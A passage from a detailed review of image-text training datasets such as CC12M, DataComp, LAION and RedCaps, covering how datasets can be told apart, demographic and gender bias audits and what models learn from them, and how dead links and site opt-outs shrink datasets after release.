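These accuracies can't be added or subtracted to work out how much each kind of information contributes, because the information overlaps. An outline of a coffee mug and the words "coffee mug" both suggest that an image came from DataComp, so a classifier that has one gains little from the other.

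Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to describe how the captions from the three datasets differed. According to its descriptions, YFCC emphasises outdoor scenes, groups of people and social events, while DataComp has products and digital graphics, often on plain backgrounds and with few people. The descriptions present CC12M as a blend of the two, with weddings and concerts as well as carefully arranged rooms and close views of clothing.

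These descriptions fit the sources. People upload pictures of their trips and parties to Flickr, while much of the web consists of shops and advertisements. Filters may add to the difference. DataComp's images contain the fewest kinds of object on average. Zeng and colleagues think this may be because its makers favoured images that resemble ImageNet's.

### Could it just be image size?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that networks can tell the datasets apart mostly for reasons that have little to do with what the pictures show. They found it suspicious that a network with 7,000 parameters could beat machine-learning researchers at a task that supposedly depends on content, and they noticed that the datasets contain images of different sizes. Networks usually need inputs of one size, here 224 × 224 pixels, so software enlarges small images and shrinks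 large ones. This resizing leaves traces; an enlarged thumbnail, for example, is blurrier than a shrunken photograph.

They trained three networks to tell YFCC, CC12M and DataComp apart, with accuracies of 84% to 87%, and then ran several tests.

When given computer-generated textures that depicted nothing, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, the source of most images about that size. They assigned 49% to 57% of the 640-pixel textures to CC12M, for which that size is more typical.

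Next, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, to disguise its original size. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.

They also tried to isolate the traces of resizing. They shrank each image to 224 × 224, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained only on this difference reached 88% to 89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the actual images.

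Finally, Saleknia and Sabokrou measured differences in content without training a classifier on dataset names. They used DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, to turn each picture into a list of features, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the pictures into three groups. Even when the groups were matched to the datasets as favourably as possible, only 46.95% of images were in the right group. They conclude that dataset classification greatly overstates differences in content.

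### How much of the difference is content?

The textures are convincing evidence that the networks use image size. The share of textures assigned to CC12M rose from about 10% to about 50% when the textures got larger, and they had no content that could explain the change. But a classifier has to choose some dataset even for a meaningless texture, so the test doesn't show how much size matters when the picture is of a beach or a coffee mug.

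The other two tests of resizing are harder to interpret. Shrinking an image to 112 × 112 removes both traces of its original size and real detail, such as small print on a package. Liu and He shrank images to 64 × 64 and still got 78.4%, though they had 100 times as many training images. At that size, even a 100-pixel thumbnail looks sharp, so much of the difference in blurriness should be gone.

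The residue also contains some content, because subtracting a blurred copy from an image leaves its fine detail, including the outlines of objects. Zeng and colleagues had already reached 71.0% accuracy with outlines and 79.2% with fine detail. The procedure also exaggerates differences in image size, because a large photo loses a lot of detail when shrunk to 224 × 224, while a thumbnail loses almost none. Accuracy is probably as high as 88% to 89% because the residue contains clues about both content and size.

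The captions are the best evidence that content matters too. "A coffee mug on a white background" could describe a photo of any size, yet the classifier identified the correct dataset for 63.8% of one-sentence captions, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. Zeng and colleagues also used the same image generator to make pictures from all three datasets' captions, and a network identified the original dataset for 58.1% of those pictures. The sizes of the original images could hardly have affected them.

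Some information about image size may still leak through. LLaVA might describe a blurry thumbnail more vaguely, and a map of object categories might have rougher borders if the image was small. But such leaks seem unlikely to explain accuracy 30 points above chance.

Captions can be this informative even though clustering scores only 47%, because clustering divides images by their largest differences, which needn't be the differences between datasets. Suppose two datasets are each half cats and half cars, but all the images in one are indoors and all those in the other are outdoors. Clustering the images into two groups would probably separate the cats from the cars. Each group would contain equal numbers from both datasets, so accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing, even though anyone could tell the datasets apart by their content.

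Saleknia and Sabokrou's results suggest that something like this happened. A linear probe trained on the same DINOv2 features, with the dataset names as labels, reached 66.91% accuracy, so the features contain information about the datasets that the three groups don't reflect. Some of that information is probably about size, since a probe could also tell DataComp images from sharpened copies 76.61% of the time. Clustering scored 50.01% on that test, about chance, as a method meant to ignore image quality should.

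They also tried sorting the images into two to ten groups, which didn't improve the match with the datasets much. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but ten groups are very few for collections that show thousands of different things.

The two papers agree more about how the datasets differ than about how much they differ. Among the correctly grouped images, Saleknia and Sabokrou found mostly outdoor views in YFCC, commercial pictures in DataComp, and people, clothing and interiors in CC12M. Zeng and colleagues describe the datasets similarly, though choosing only the correctly grouped images makes each dataset look more uniform than it is.

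The 84.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the content differs. The 63.8% from captions is a better guide, though it is probably too low because a single sentence leaves out most of a picture. Finding out how much of the remaining difference comes from size and how much from content would require a different experiment, such as repeating the test with images that had the same original size in all three datasets.

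Image size also depends partly on how people built the datasets. Google's filters for Conceptual Captions dropped images of 400 pixels or less on either side, which probably explains why the networks so rarely assigned 100-pixel textures to its successor, CC12M.

### Does it matter for a trained model?

A high score doesn't mean that either dataset will produce a worse model. Liu and He's network reached 85.0% accuracy on YFCC, CC12M and LAION, so it must have told CC12M from LAION most of the time. Yet Nguyen and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on these two datasets were similarly robust. A low score doesn't rule out problems, since similar datasets can share the same gaps.

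Training on one dataset and testing on another is more informative. Liu and He did this with a method that learns to match altered copies of the same image, so it needs no labels. The table gives part of their results, and lower numbers are better.

| Trained on | Tested on YFCC | Tested on CC12M | Tested on DataComp | Tested on LAION | Average of six datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
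| YFCC | 1.761 | 2.202 | 2.668 | 2.764 | 2.251 |
| CC12M | 1.971 | 1.759 | 1.885 | 1.874 | 1.912 |
| DataComp | 2.216 | 1.891 | 1.772 | 1.801 | 1.977 |
| Equal mix of all six | 1.940 | 1.841 | 1.822 | 1.847 | 1.871 |

Each model did best on the dataset it was trained on. The model trained on YFCC did much worse on web images from DataComp and LAION, while the one trained on DataComp did nearly as well on LAION as on its own data. The model trained on an equal mix of the datasets, with the same total number of images, had the best average. These numbers measure how well a model matches altered copies of images, not how well it recognises what they show. A second training method produced the same pattern with much smaller differences.

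There is also direct evidence that a trained model can reproduce the look of its training data. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of the three datasets, then trained a network to identify which generator made each picture. It was correct 77.6% of the time, not far below the 82.0% for real images.

Differences unrelated to an image's content can also cause errors. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders and found that CLIP and similar models retain the most information about resizing and compression. They also had the encoders search for a second photo of the same object, taken with a different type of camera. One model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to below 85% when the other photos in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query, because it sometimes matched the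 camera instead of the object.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) that models learn to use such traces because they correlate with certain subjects in the training data. In a re-release of LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. They trained CLIP models on three subsets of equal size, in which the link between subject and camera settings was stronger than usual, unchanged or weaker. The stronger the link, the worse the model was at recognising objects.

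To strengthen the link between camera settings and topics, Stojnić and colleagues kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, and to weaken it they evened out the topics. This makes the comparison flawed, because the subsets also differed in how varied and balanced their topics were, which could itself affect recognition.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the same ImageNet pictures and changing only their JPEG compression. When each class usually had its own compression setting, the trained model was less accurate on ordinary test images. A weak link between class and compression made no noticeable difference. The link in the original ImageNet is also weak, so it probably does little harm to accuracy on ordinary test images.

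The harm may be greater when the test images differ from the training images. Stojnić and colleagues added a small component to trained models to suppress traces of compression. This often improved accuracy on sketches, renditions and corrupted photographs, especially for CLIP-type models, though it sometimes lowered DINOv2's accuracy.

The same thing could happen when a developer mixes sources. If most of the small, blurry images in a mixture are product shots from DataComp and most of the sharp ones are outdoor photos from YFCC, a model could learn to treat blur as a sign of a product. Dataset classification can show that such a clue exists. To test whether a model relies on it, the developer could blur some outdoor photos and see whether the model starts to mistake their contents for products.

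## How people are depicted, and what models learn from it

If the blurry images in a training set mostly show products, a model can learn to connect blur with products. It can learn to connect men with crime in the same way. Changpinyo and colleagues counted words in the captions of Conceptual 12M, but this method can miss such links, so other researchers have labelled the people shown in the images.

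### Who appears in Conceptual Captions

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) labelled 35,347 people in 18,889 images from Conceptual Captions (CC3M). They used every validation image that they confirmed showed a person, plus a random sample of the training images. Three crowd workers judged each person's age, gender, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity, and the majority answer became the label. For the first four attributes, workers saw only a cropped picture of the person, so that the setting wouldn't influence them.

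| Attribute | Most common | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | men 63.6% | women 35.1% |
| Skin tone | lighter 79.7% | darker 15.7% |
| Ethnicity | White 62.5% | 0.6% to 10% for each other group |
| Age | adults of 30 to 64, 45.6% | |
| Emotion | neutral 47.1% | happy 35.7%; sad, afraid or angry 2.3% |
| Activity | posing 28.6% | |

Elsewhere the paper gives the share with darker skin as 17.5%. The differences are larger for combinations of attributes, with 13,651 White men but only 823 Black women. Workers also labelled 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men as doing sports. Press photos of award shows and football matches would produce this pattern, though nobody has checked how many of the images are press photos.

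CC3M is slightly more balanced than the hand-captioned MS-COCO when only people with a label are counted. Women make up 36% of people with a gender label in CC3M and 33% in MS-COCO, and people with darker skin make up 16% of those with a skin-tone label in CC3M and 12% in MS-COCO. Garcia and colleagues conclude that CC3M is more unbalanced, because the gap between the shares of men and women is 28.5 percentage points there and 23.7 in MS-COCO. This comparison is misleading because unlabelled people shrink the gap, and in MS-COCO the shares of men and women add up to only 71.1%, presumably because many people in its photos are too small or hidden to judge.

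The labels record how people look to the workers, 73.8% of whom were from the United States. Workers agreed almost perfectly on gender, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement). They agreed much less on ethnicity (0.41) and least on six types of skin tone (0.24), though agreement on skin tone rose to 0.59 when Garcia and colleagues merged the six types into lighter and darker.

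### Testing models on the labelled images

Garcia and colleagues used these images to test two captioning models trained on CC3M. They masked words that reveal gender, such as "actress" and "his", in the models' captions, then trained a classifier to predict the person's gender from the remaining words. It was right 74.7% of the time for one model and 76.7% for the other, compared with 50% for random guessing.

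That alone doesn't show that the models are biased, because accurate captions will differ if more of the men are playing football. The dataset's own captions gave 73% to 74% on the same test. The models added only 2.0 and 2.7 points, about as much as results varied between runs. The evidence that models exaggerate differences is stronger for age, where they added 7.9 and 6.2 points. For skin tone, one model added 6.2 points and the other reduced the difference by 2.4.

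The other two tests used models that hadn't been trained specifically on CC3M, so they are weaker evidence of what a model learns from it. OpenAI's CLIP ranked the correct caption in its top ten for 63.1% of images of men and 59.1% of images of women. It did better on babies and children (74.0%) than on adults (55.9%), although adults are far more common in CC3M. It also did 2.4 points better on people with darker skin. Garcia and colleagues suggest that this is because captions mention skin tone more often when it is dark, but only 318 images showed people with darker skin, so the difference could be due to chance.

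Garcia and colleagues also gave captions from CC3M to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many of these captions just say "person", partly because Google replaced names with general words, so they leave the person's appearance to the generator. In a hand-labelled sample of 100 images, neutral captions produced 47.4% men and 35.5% women, and 54.0% lighter and 26.6% darker skin. Garcia and colleagues describe this as a tendency to generate White men, but the photographs in CC3M are more skewed than the generated images.

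Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 36 of the 4,614 generated images as unsafe. Women accounted for 51.6% of the flagged images but 35.0% of the originals. With so few flagged images, the difference could be due to chance. The generator could also be producing more sexual images of women, or the checker could be more likely to flag an image if it shows a woman.

### Labelling 200 million people in LAION-400M

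Earlier audits of LAION had mostly relied on samples or text. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe reported pornography and malign stereotypes in LAION-400M. Two years later, *Into the LAION's Den*, by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, compared samples of captions from LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B. Software rated 0.298% of the LAION-400M sample and 0.344% of the LAION-2B sample as hateful, targeted or aggressive, a relative increase of 15%, or at least 12% after allowing for sampling error.

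Birhane and colleagues attribute the increase in the share of hateful text to scale. However, they acknowledge that LAION's makers also filtered the larger dataset less strictly, which could explain the increase on its own.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling people across the whole dataset by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. Software detected 277 million people, and 200 million remained after the researchers dropped those less than 30 pixels wide or high. Three vision-language models labelled samples of these people. The researchers used the examples on which the models agreed to train two classifiers, which then labelled everyone.

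The classifiers labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women. LAION's CLIP filter may have contributed to this gap, since Hong and colleagues found that a similar filter raised the share of male faces in CommonPool. The classifiers labelled about 28% of the people as White, roughly four times as many as they labelled as Black, the next largest group. More than half of the people had no clear race label, so those labelled White made up over 56% of the people with a clear label.

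To study links with crime, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest". For each group they calculated

Δ = (share of the group in images with crime words / its share in all images) − 1

Δ is the percentage difference between a group's share of these images and its share of the whole dataset, leaving out images with unclear or mixed labels. It was +57% for men, +206% for Middle Eastern people, +51% for Black people, and −22% for both White and East Asian people. Middle Eastern people were thus about three times as common in these images as in the whole dataset. Captions for men and for Middle Eastern people were also more often negative. Among captions that weren't neutral, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

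These numbers show which groups appear alongside crime words, but not who is accused in the captions. The crime words include "prosecution", "corruption" and "assault", so the person pictured could be a lawyer, a journalist or a victim. A model that matches whole images with whole captions may still learn to associate the groups with crime words, because its training includes no information about which person a word refers to.

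Girrbach and colleagues also had a model describe each person and looked for topics that were unusually common in the descriptions of each group. They used pointwise mutual information,

PMI(i,t) = log [P(i,t) / (P(i) P(t))]

which is zero when group i and topic t are unrelated. Weapons and the military scored high for Middle Eastern men, markets for Southeast Asian women, and ice hockey and ageing for White men. Some of the results are less meaningful. "Curling" was the second-highest topic for Black women, most likely because the descriptions mention curly hair.

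### How far to trust the race labels

Two people and the classifiers labelled the same 648 images. The annotators and the gender classifier sometimes disagreed about whether someone's gender was clear, but an annotator never chose "woman" where the classifier chose "man", or the reverse. For race and ethnicity, the average agreement (kappa) between the classifier and a person was 0.638, close to the 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore reproduces human impressions about as well as one could expect, given that human impressions of race are themselves unreliable.

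The link between Middle Eastern people and crime words may also be partly circular. Girrbach and colleagues searched captions for related countries and terms to find candidate images for training the race classifier. The classifier was given the whole person, including clothes and some background. If many of the training pictures from the Middle East showed soldiers, it may have learned to treat a uniform in a desert as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern, which would inflate the group's link with violence. Repeating the count with only the faces would help test this.

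### Predicting a model's bias from its data

Girrbach and colleagues used the labels to compare gender bias in LAION-400M with bias in models trained on it. They took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from one list and 356 from another. For each word c, they found the images that have c in their captions and show only men or only women. They measured bias in the data as f(c), the share of these images that show women.

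To measure bias in a CLIP model, they compared the word with a separate set of images of women, F, and of men, M:

d(c) = [mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M] / standard deviation of its similarity to all the images

They then fitted a straight line, d(c) ≈ α + β f(c), and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in d between words that the line predicts. For one CLIP model and the larger list of words, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which images they used for F and M. Eleven other CLIP models showed similar trends. The fit was worse for the smaller list, which has more adjectives and other general words.

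Girrbach and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate up to 100 usable images for each word and measured the share that showed women. R² was 0.64 for one version of the model and 0.63 for another. They summarise these results by saying that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias.

The 60% to 70% figure is an R², which measures how well the data predict which words lean towards men or women. It does not measure whether the model exaggerates the difference, so it does not mean that the data cause 60% to 70% of the bias and the model adds the rest. Suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training images for three occupations, and a model generates women 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the model has doubled both imbalances.

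The unexplained 30% to 40% may not come from the model either. Some of it must be noise, because words were included if they appeared as few as 100 times. Some probably comes from indirect links in the data. If "cockpit" often occurs with men and "pilot" often occurs with "cockpit", a model could link pilots with men even if the pictures captioned "pilot" were balanced. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points.

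A good fit also doesn't prove that these images caused the bias. Most large collections of web images probably show more male than female sailors, so counts from LAION might predict the bias of a model trained on other images. The Stable Diffusion results hint at this, since that model's training images came from LAION-5B and the line fitted about as well as it did for CLIP. Testing models trained on RedCaps or YFCC would show how much of the prediction is specific to LAION. For race, Girrbach and colleagues found too few images of non-White people for each word to reach a conclusion.

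### Comparing hundreds of public models

Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 models trained on 24 datasets. They used the pasted-together car scenes of UrbanCars and also CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, to test whether a model can tell blond hair from other hair. They divided the CelebA photos into four groups by hair colour and gender and recorded each model's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, usually blond men. The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

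| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

As a rough estimate from squaring the CelebA correlations, the amount of data alone explains about 32% of the variation in rank, and model size alone about 23%. These shares overlap because developers often train larger models on more data. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse on CelebA in 16 of 26 cases. Making a model larger therefore doesn't seem to help there, but the study has no equally clean comparison for the amount of data.

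They also report that curated data improved accuracy on the worst group by up to 25 points over unfiltered data of similar size. This figure comes from UrbanCars, which doesn't test how models treat people. On CelebA, the same two datasets gave 78.0% and 77.7%. The comparison also averages over different sets of models. The "unfiltered" dataset may itself have been filtered, since it is the same size as the set of 2.5 billion pairs that Xu and colleagues selected with a cap on common entries.

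*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* reaches a different conclusion about filtering. It covers 131 CLIP models and measures whether they place some groups closer than others to pleasant words and images, using a score built like Girrbach and colleagues' d(c). A regression then predicts the score:

d = β₀ + β₁ log(model size) + β₂ architecture + β₃ dataset + β₄ log(dataset size) + random effects + error

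The choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, and architecture hardly mattered. Datasets filtered by neural networks tended to produce more biased models, whereas Sarridis and colleagues associate curation with less bias. The two studies measure different things, and a model can recognise blond men accurately while still placing European American names closer to pleasant words than African American names.

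The bias score's 26 tests also include some where a high score is hardly a fault, such as whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects, or musical instruments more strongly than weapons. In the regression, each dataset normally has only one size, so it is hard to separate the effect of its size from the effect of its contents.

More data doesn't help on every measure. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compares CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The models chose between eight labels for a set of portraits, and the average probability they assigned to "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 with the smaller dataset to 0.65 with the larger one. ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5%. Like the audit of hateful text, this comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size, because the larger dataset was also filtered less strictly.

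### Balancing the data and training again

The best way to find out whether data cause a bias is to change the data and train the model again. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did this with more than 150 CLIP models, each trained on a billion pairs from Google's WebLI. They defined the association between gender and occupation in the data as the largest gap, over all occupations, in

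|P(occupation | man) − P(occupation | woman)|

One version of the data was unchanged. A second left out about 10% of the pairs to even out the numbers of men and women and weaken the links between gender and occupation. A third also weakened the links between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases, because a model might otherwise connect pilots with men by associating both with machines.

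Balancing made the models favor "man" over "woman" less for images that gave no reason to choose either, and it weakened the link between occupations and gender. Balancing the related things as well helped with the first bias but left the second stronger than balancing occupations alone did, probably because the software couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also switched between the original and balanced data during training. The general preference for "man" depended mostly on which data came last, even when it made up only the final 10% of training. The link between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. This is much stronger evidence that data cause bias than any correlation across public models, because the researchers controlled what changed.

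It is also evidence that balancing isn't enough. The researchers trained a SigLIP model, which uses a newer version of CLIP's training method, on 10 billion examples from a better-filtered part of WebLI. They then showed it a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had it choose which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest gap between men and women for any occupation, in percentage points.

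| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing removed between 12% and 28% of the gap. The rest could come from the training method or from links in the data that balancing missed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues inferred gender and occupation from the images and texts, so any mistakes would have left some of the imbalance in place.

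### Leaving people out

Another option is to remove most pictures of people, as the RedCaps team did with a face detector. Nobody seems to have measured the effect by training otherwise identical models with and without these pictures, but the balancing experiments provide indirect evidence because balancing happened to remove many images of people. The resulting models were better at classifying images and worse at matching them with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues explain that ImageNet and similar tests contain few people, while more than 40% of the examples in MS-COCO include them. A developer who checked only ImageNet would therefore conclude that removing people did no harm.

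Balancing doesn't always make caption matching worse. With the SigLIP model and its better-filtered data, it slightly improved results on both kinds of test. But that dataset still had plenty of people, whereas RedCaps has only about 19,000 images with identifiable faces. This gives a model few examples from which to learn facial expressions or how to tell a bride from a bridesmaid.

Removing people also makes a dataset harder to audit. If Black women were as rare among those 19,000 images as they are among the people in CC3M, there would be about 440 of them, far too few to measure their links with thousands of occupations and social roles. A model trained on such a dataset may learn few stereotypes from it, but a developer who later trains the model on pictures of people could easily introduce some.

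Blurring faces hides people's identities while keeping them in the images. Gadre and colleagues blurred the faces in DataComp's training images, but the resulting models classified race, gender and age with accuracy well above chance. Hair, clothes and captions remain after blurring, and a face detector is likely to miss some faces. The models also made more mistakes about some groups than others. On the FairFace dataset, they misclassified 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men as women.

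## How deleted links and site opt-outs change a dataset after release

Datasets also lose images after release without any decision by their makers. RedCaps, CC12M, LAION and CommonPool are lists of links, so each user can download only the images that the host websites still supply.

### How much is missing

Nguyen and colleagues had 9.59 million of the 12.42 million pairs in CC12M for their comparison of six sources, but 11.88 million of the 12.01 million in RedCaps. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* describes another 2022 copy of CC12M with 9.70 million pairs. A March 2023 download of CC3M for *DialogCC* (first posted in 2022) yielded 2.78 million training images.

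In 2025, two teams tried to download the images from the same random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool links. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21.4% of the links failed in April. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team retrieved 9.8 million of the images.

| Dataset | Pairs released (millions) | Pairs in the copy (millions) | Share | Copy used by |
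| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC3M, training set | 3.3 | 2.78 | 84% | *DialogCC* |
| CC12M | 12.42 | 9.70 | 78% | *Caption supervision enables robust learners* |
| CC12M | 12.42 | 9.59 | 77% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| RedCaps | 12.01 | 11.88 | 99% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| CommonPool, sample | 12.8 | 10.1 | 79% | Hong and colleagues |
| CommonPool, sample | 12.8 | 9.8 | 77% | Lee and colleagues |

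The two copies of CC12M are about the same size but don't necessarily contain the same pairs. Judging by size alone, they could share as few as 6.9 million. The true number is probably much higher, because anyone who tries a dead link will fail to get the image.

Nguyen and colleagues don't say why their copies were incomplete, and dead links may not be the only reason. Four years later, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported new captions for about 11.5 million CC12M images, or 93% of the original list. Dead links seldom work again, so either the later team had access to an older stored copy, or the 2022 teams lost pairs for other reasons, such as connections that timed out.

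CommonPool gives a better estimate of the rate of loss, because its makers had downloaded every image by early 2023. It lost 21.4% in about two years, or roughly 11% a year. Oh and colleagues had tried 371.8 million DataComp links by 3 April 2026 and fetched 76.1% of them, which suggests a loss of about 9% a year, though for a different set of links. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead roughly a year after its release.

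Much of the loss happens before release. Gadre and colleagues could download less than half of the images they tried to collect for CommonPool, so the pool already consisted only of images that were still available.

A working link can also return the wrong picture, because whoever controls the address can replace the image. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker could use this to plant harmful training data. CommonPool's list includes a fingerprint (a hash) of each original file, so users can check for changes, but a host that only recompresses a picture would also change its fingerprint.

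### When loss changes the mix

Random losses shrink a dataset without changing its mix of content, except by chance. Losses cause selection bias when some kinds of images are more likely to disappear than others, for example if shops take down pictures of old products or people delete pictures of themselves.

Suppose product photos make up 30% of a dataset, and 60% of them remain available, compared with 84% of everything else. Then 77% of the whole dataset remains, the same share as in Nguyen and colleagues' copy of CC12M, and product photos fall to 23% of what is left.

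A loss of 1%, as in RedCaps, can hardly affect common subjects but could remove every image of a rare one. Nguyen and colleagues' copy lacked about 129,000 pairs. All of the roughly 19,000 images with identifiable faces could be among them, and no one could tell from the total.

This bias is easier to measure than most, because the list still has the caption and address of every lost image. A user can calculate the survival rate for each website or caption word and reweight the remaining pairs. Reweighting doesn't work when a site's images are all gone, which is common. Of the 2.7 million failed links in the CommonPool sample, Hong and colleagues traced 1.5 million to websites from which no image could be downloaded. One of these sites, specsserver.com, had supplied 0.4% of CommonPool and now shows a login screen.

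### Is the loss random?

Hong and colleagues compared 1,000 images that they could download with 1,000 that they couldn't, using the measurements that CommonPool's makers had recorded.

| Average | Downloaded | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP score | 0.207 | 0.211 |
| Faces detected per image | 0.558 | 0.587 |
| Image size | 390.2 | 404.0 |

They call the differences slight but statistically significant, with p below 0.001 for all three. The p-value for faces can't be right if each group had only 1,000 images. Each image has a whole number of faces, so counts with these averages must vary by some minimum amount, and even that much variation would produce a gap this large by chance nearly one time in ten. Perhaps the test used more images than the paper states.

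Even if the gap is real, losing a fifth of the images at these rates would lower the average number of faces by only about 1%.

Links whose captions mentioned invoices, credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than the rest, while those whose captions mentioned résumés failed much less often. So the loss isn't entirely random, but the evidence from CommonPool doesn't suggest that it has changed the overall mix much. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for CC12M, where links to shops and news sites may fail at different rates.

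Filters that users apply after downloading can change a dataset more than failed downloads do. Oh and colleagues lost 23.9% of the links they tried to failed downloads, and another 34.9% when they dropped images less than 256 pixels on their shorter side. If small images are mostly product shots, as they may be in DataComp, this rule would change the mix of images far more than dead links do.

### Deletion as a way to opt out of RedCaps

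Desai and colleagues released their dataset as links, partly to save storage and partly so that a picture would disappear from later downloads if its owner deleted the Reddit post. They also offered a form through which anyone could ask for an image-text pair to be removed. They accepted that this would make experiments hard to reproduce exactly because they considered the right to opt out more important. They planned to update the dataset every year and withdraw each old version a few weeks after replacing it.

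Distributing links instead of images gives people only limited protection. Deleting a post doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded, or models trained on them. The RedCaps list still contains the caption, the poster's username and a link to the post until its makers publish a new version. RedCaps also includes pictures hosted on Imgur and Flickr, so if someone deletes a Reddit post but leaves the picture on Imgur, the link in RedCaps still works.

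Desai and colleagues expected few losses. They wrote that people very rarely delete posts more than six months old, and that the image hosts were unlikely to restrict access because they had been freely accessible for a decade. The 99% survival in Nguyen and colleagues' copy fits this expectation, but Nguyen's team used the copy within about a year of the dataset's release.

Reddit has since become much less open. In 2023, it began charging for heavy use of its API, which programs use to read its posts. It also cut off general access to Pushshift, an outside archive that Desai and colleagues had used to find posts. Imgur announced the same year that it would delete old uploads not tied to an account. In 2024, Reddit changed its robots.txt file, which lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit, to exclude most crawlers. In 2025, it sued Anthropic and later Perplexity, accusing them of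 taking its content without permission.

The RedCaps download program fetches pictures straight from the image hosts, so Reddit's changes don't by themselves break the dataset's links. They do make it harder to add newer posts, which was how Desai and colleagues expected to make up for deletions. Imgur's policy threatens the existing image-text pairs more directly.

### Signs of refusal in CommonPool

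Some downloads fail because the website refuses the request. In April 2025, dead links caused 35.4% of the failures in Hong and colleagues' sample, and denied permission caused 19.0%. Some of the refused images still opened in an ordinary browser, so the sites were probably blocking the download program. In Oh and colleagues' larger crawl, refusals (6.5% of all links tried) were about as common as missing files (6.4%).

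Lee and colleagues looked for other signs that owners didn't want their pictures used. They studied pairs with English captions from two random samples of CommonPool and could download 4.8 million images from the smaller sample and 47.7 million from the larger.

Copyright notices were rare. The researchers searched the captions, the text visible in the images and the metadata that cameras and editing software store in image files. In the larger sample, 2.55% of the pairs had a notice in at least one of these places, nearly always in the metadata. At that rate, about 122 million English pairs in all of CommonPool would have a notice. A picture without one may still be under copyright, since protection in the United States is automatic.

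Watermarks were more common, appearing on 106 of the 955 random images that Lee and colleagues checked by hand (11%, with a margin of error of about 2 points). Software is poor at finding them. LAION-5B includes a watermark score for each image, but at the usual threshold the score caught only 51% of the watermarked images in a hand-labelled sample, and 66% of the images it flagged had no watermark.

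The researchers read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images in the smaller sample, about 45% of the total. Of the pairs from these domains, 60% came from ones that prohibit scraping, and 33% from ones that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use. The 60% doesn't apply to CommonPool as a whole, because the other domains may have different rules. It is also uncertain for the 50 domains, because nearly half of their pairs came from companies that store or deliver images for other websites. The terms of Amazon's storage service, for example, don't show what a photographer who uses it would allow. CommonPool lists the address of each image but not of the page where it appeared, so the list alone isn't enough to find the right terms.

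Of the pairs for which the researchers found robots.txt rules for any crawler, 48% came from sites that completely ban GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and 28% came from sites that completely ban Common Crawl's crawler. Among pairs from sites whose files name GPTBot, the share from sites that completely ban it is 93%, but a high share is expected there because a site has little reason to name GPTBot except to restrict it.

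Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that these sites added their bans after Common Crawl had archived them. Someone who downloads CommonPool today still requests images from these sites. The bans on GPTBot and CCBot don't cover the download program because it doesn't identify itself as either one, and Hong and colleagues found that it doesn't check robots.txt. By default, it obeys a separate tag that sites can attach to each image, and this tag accounted for about 51,000 of the failed downloads. But the program requests the whole file before acting on the tag, so the site still uses bandwidth to send the image.

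### What a dataset loses if its makers comply

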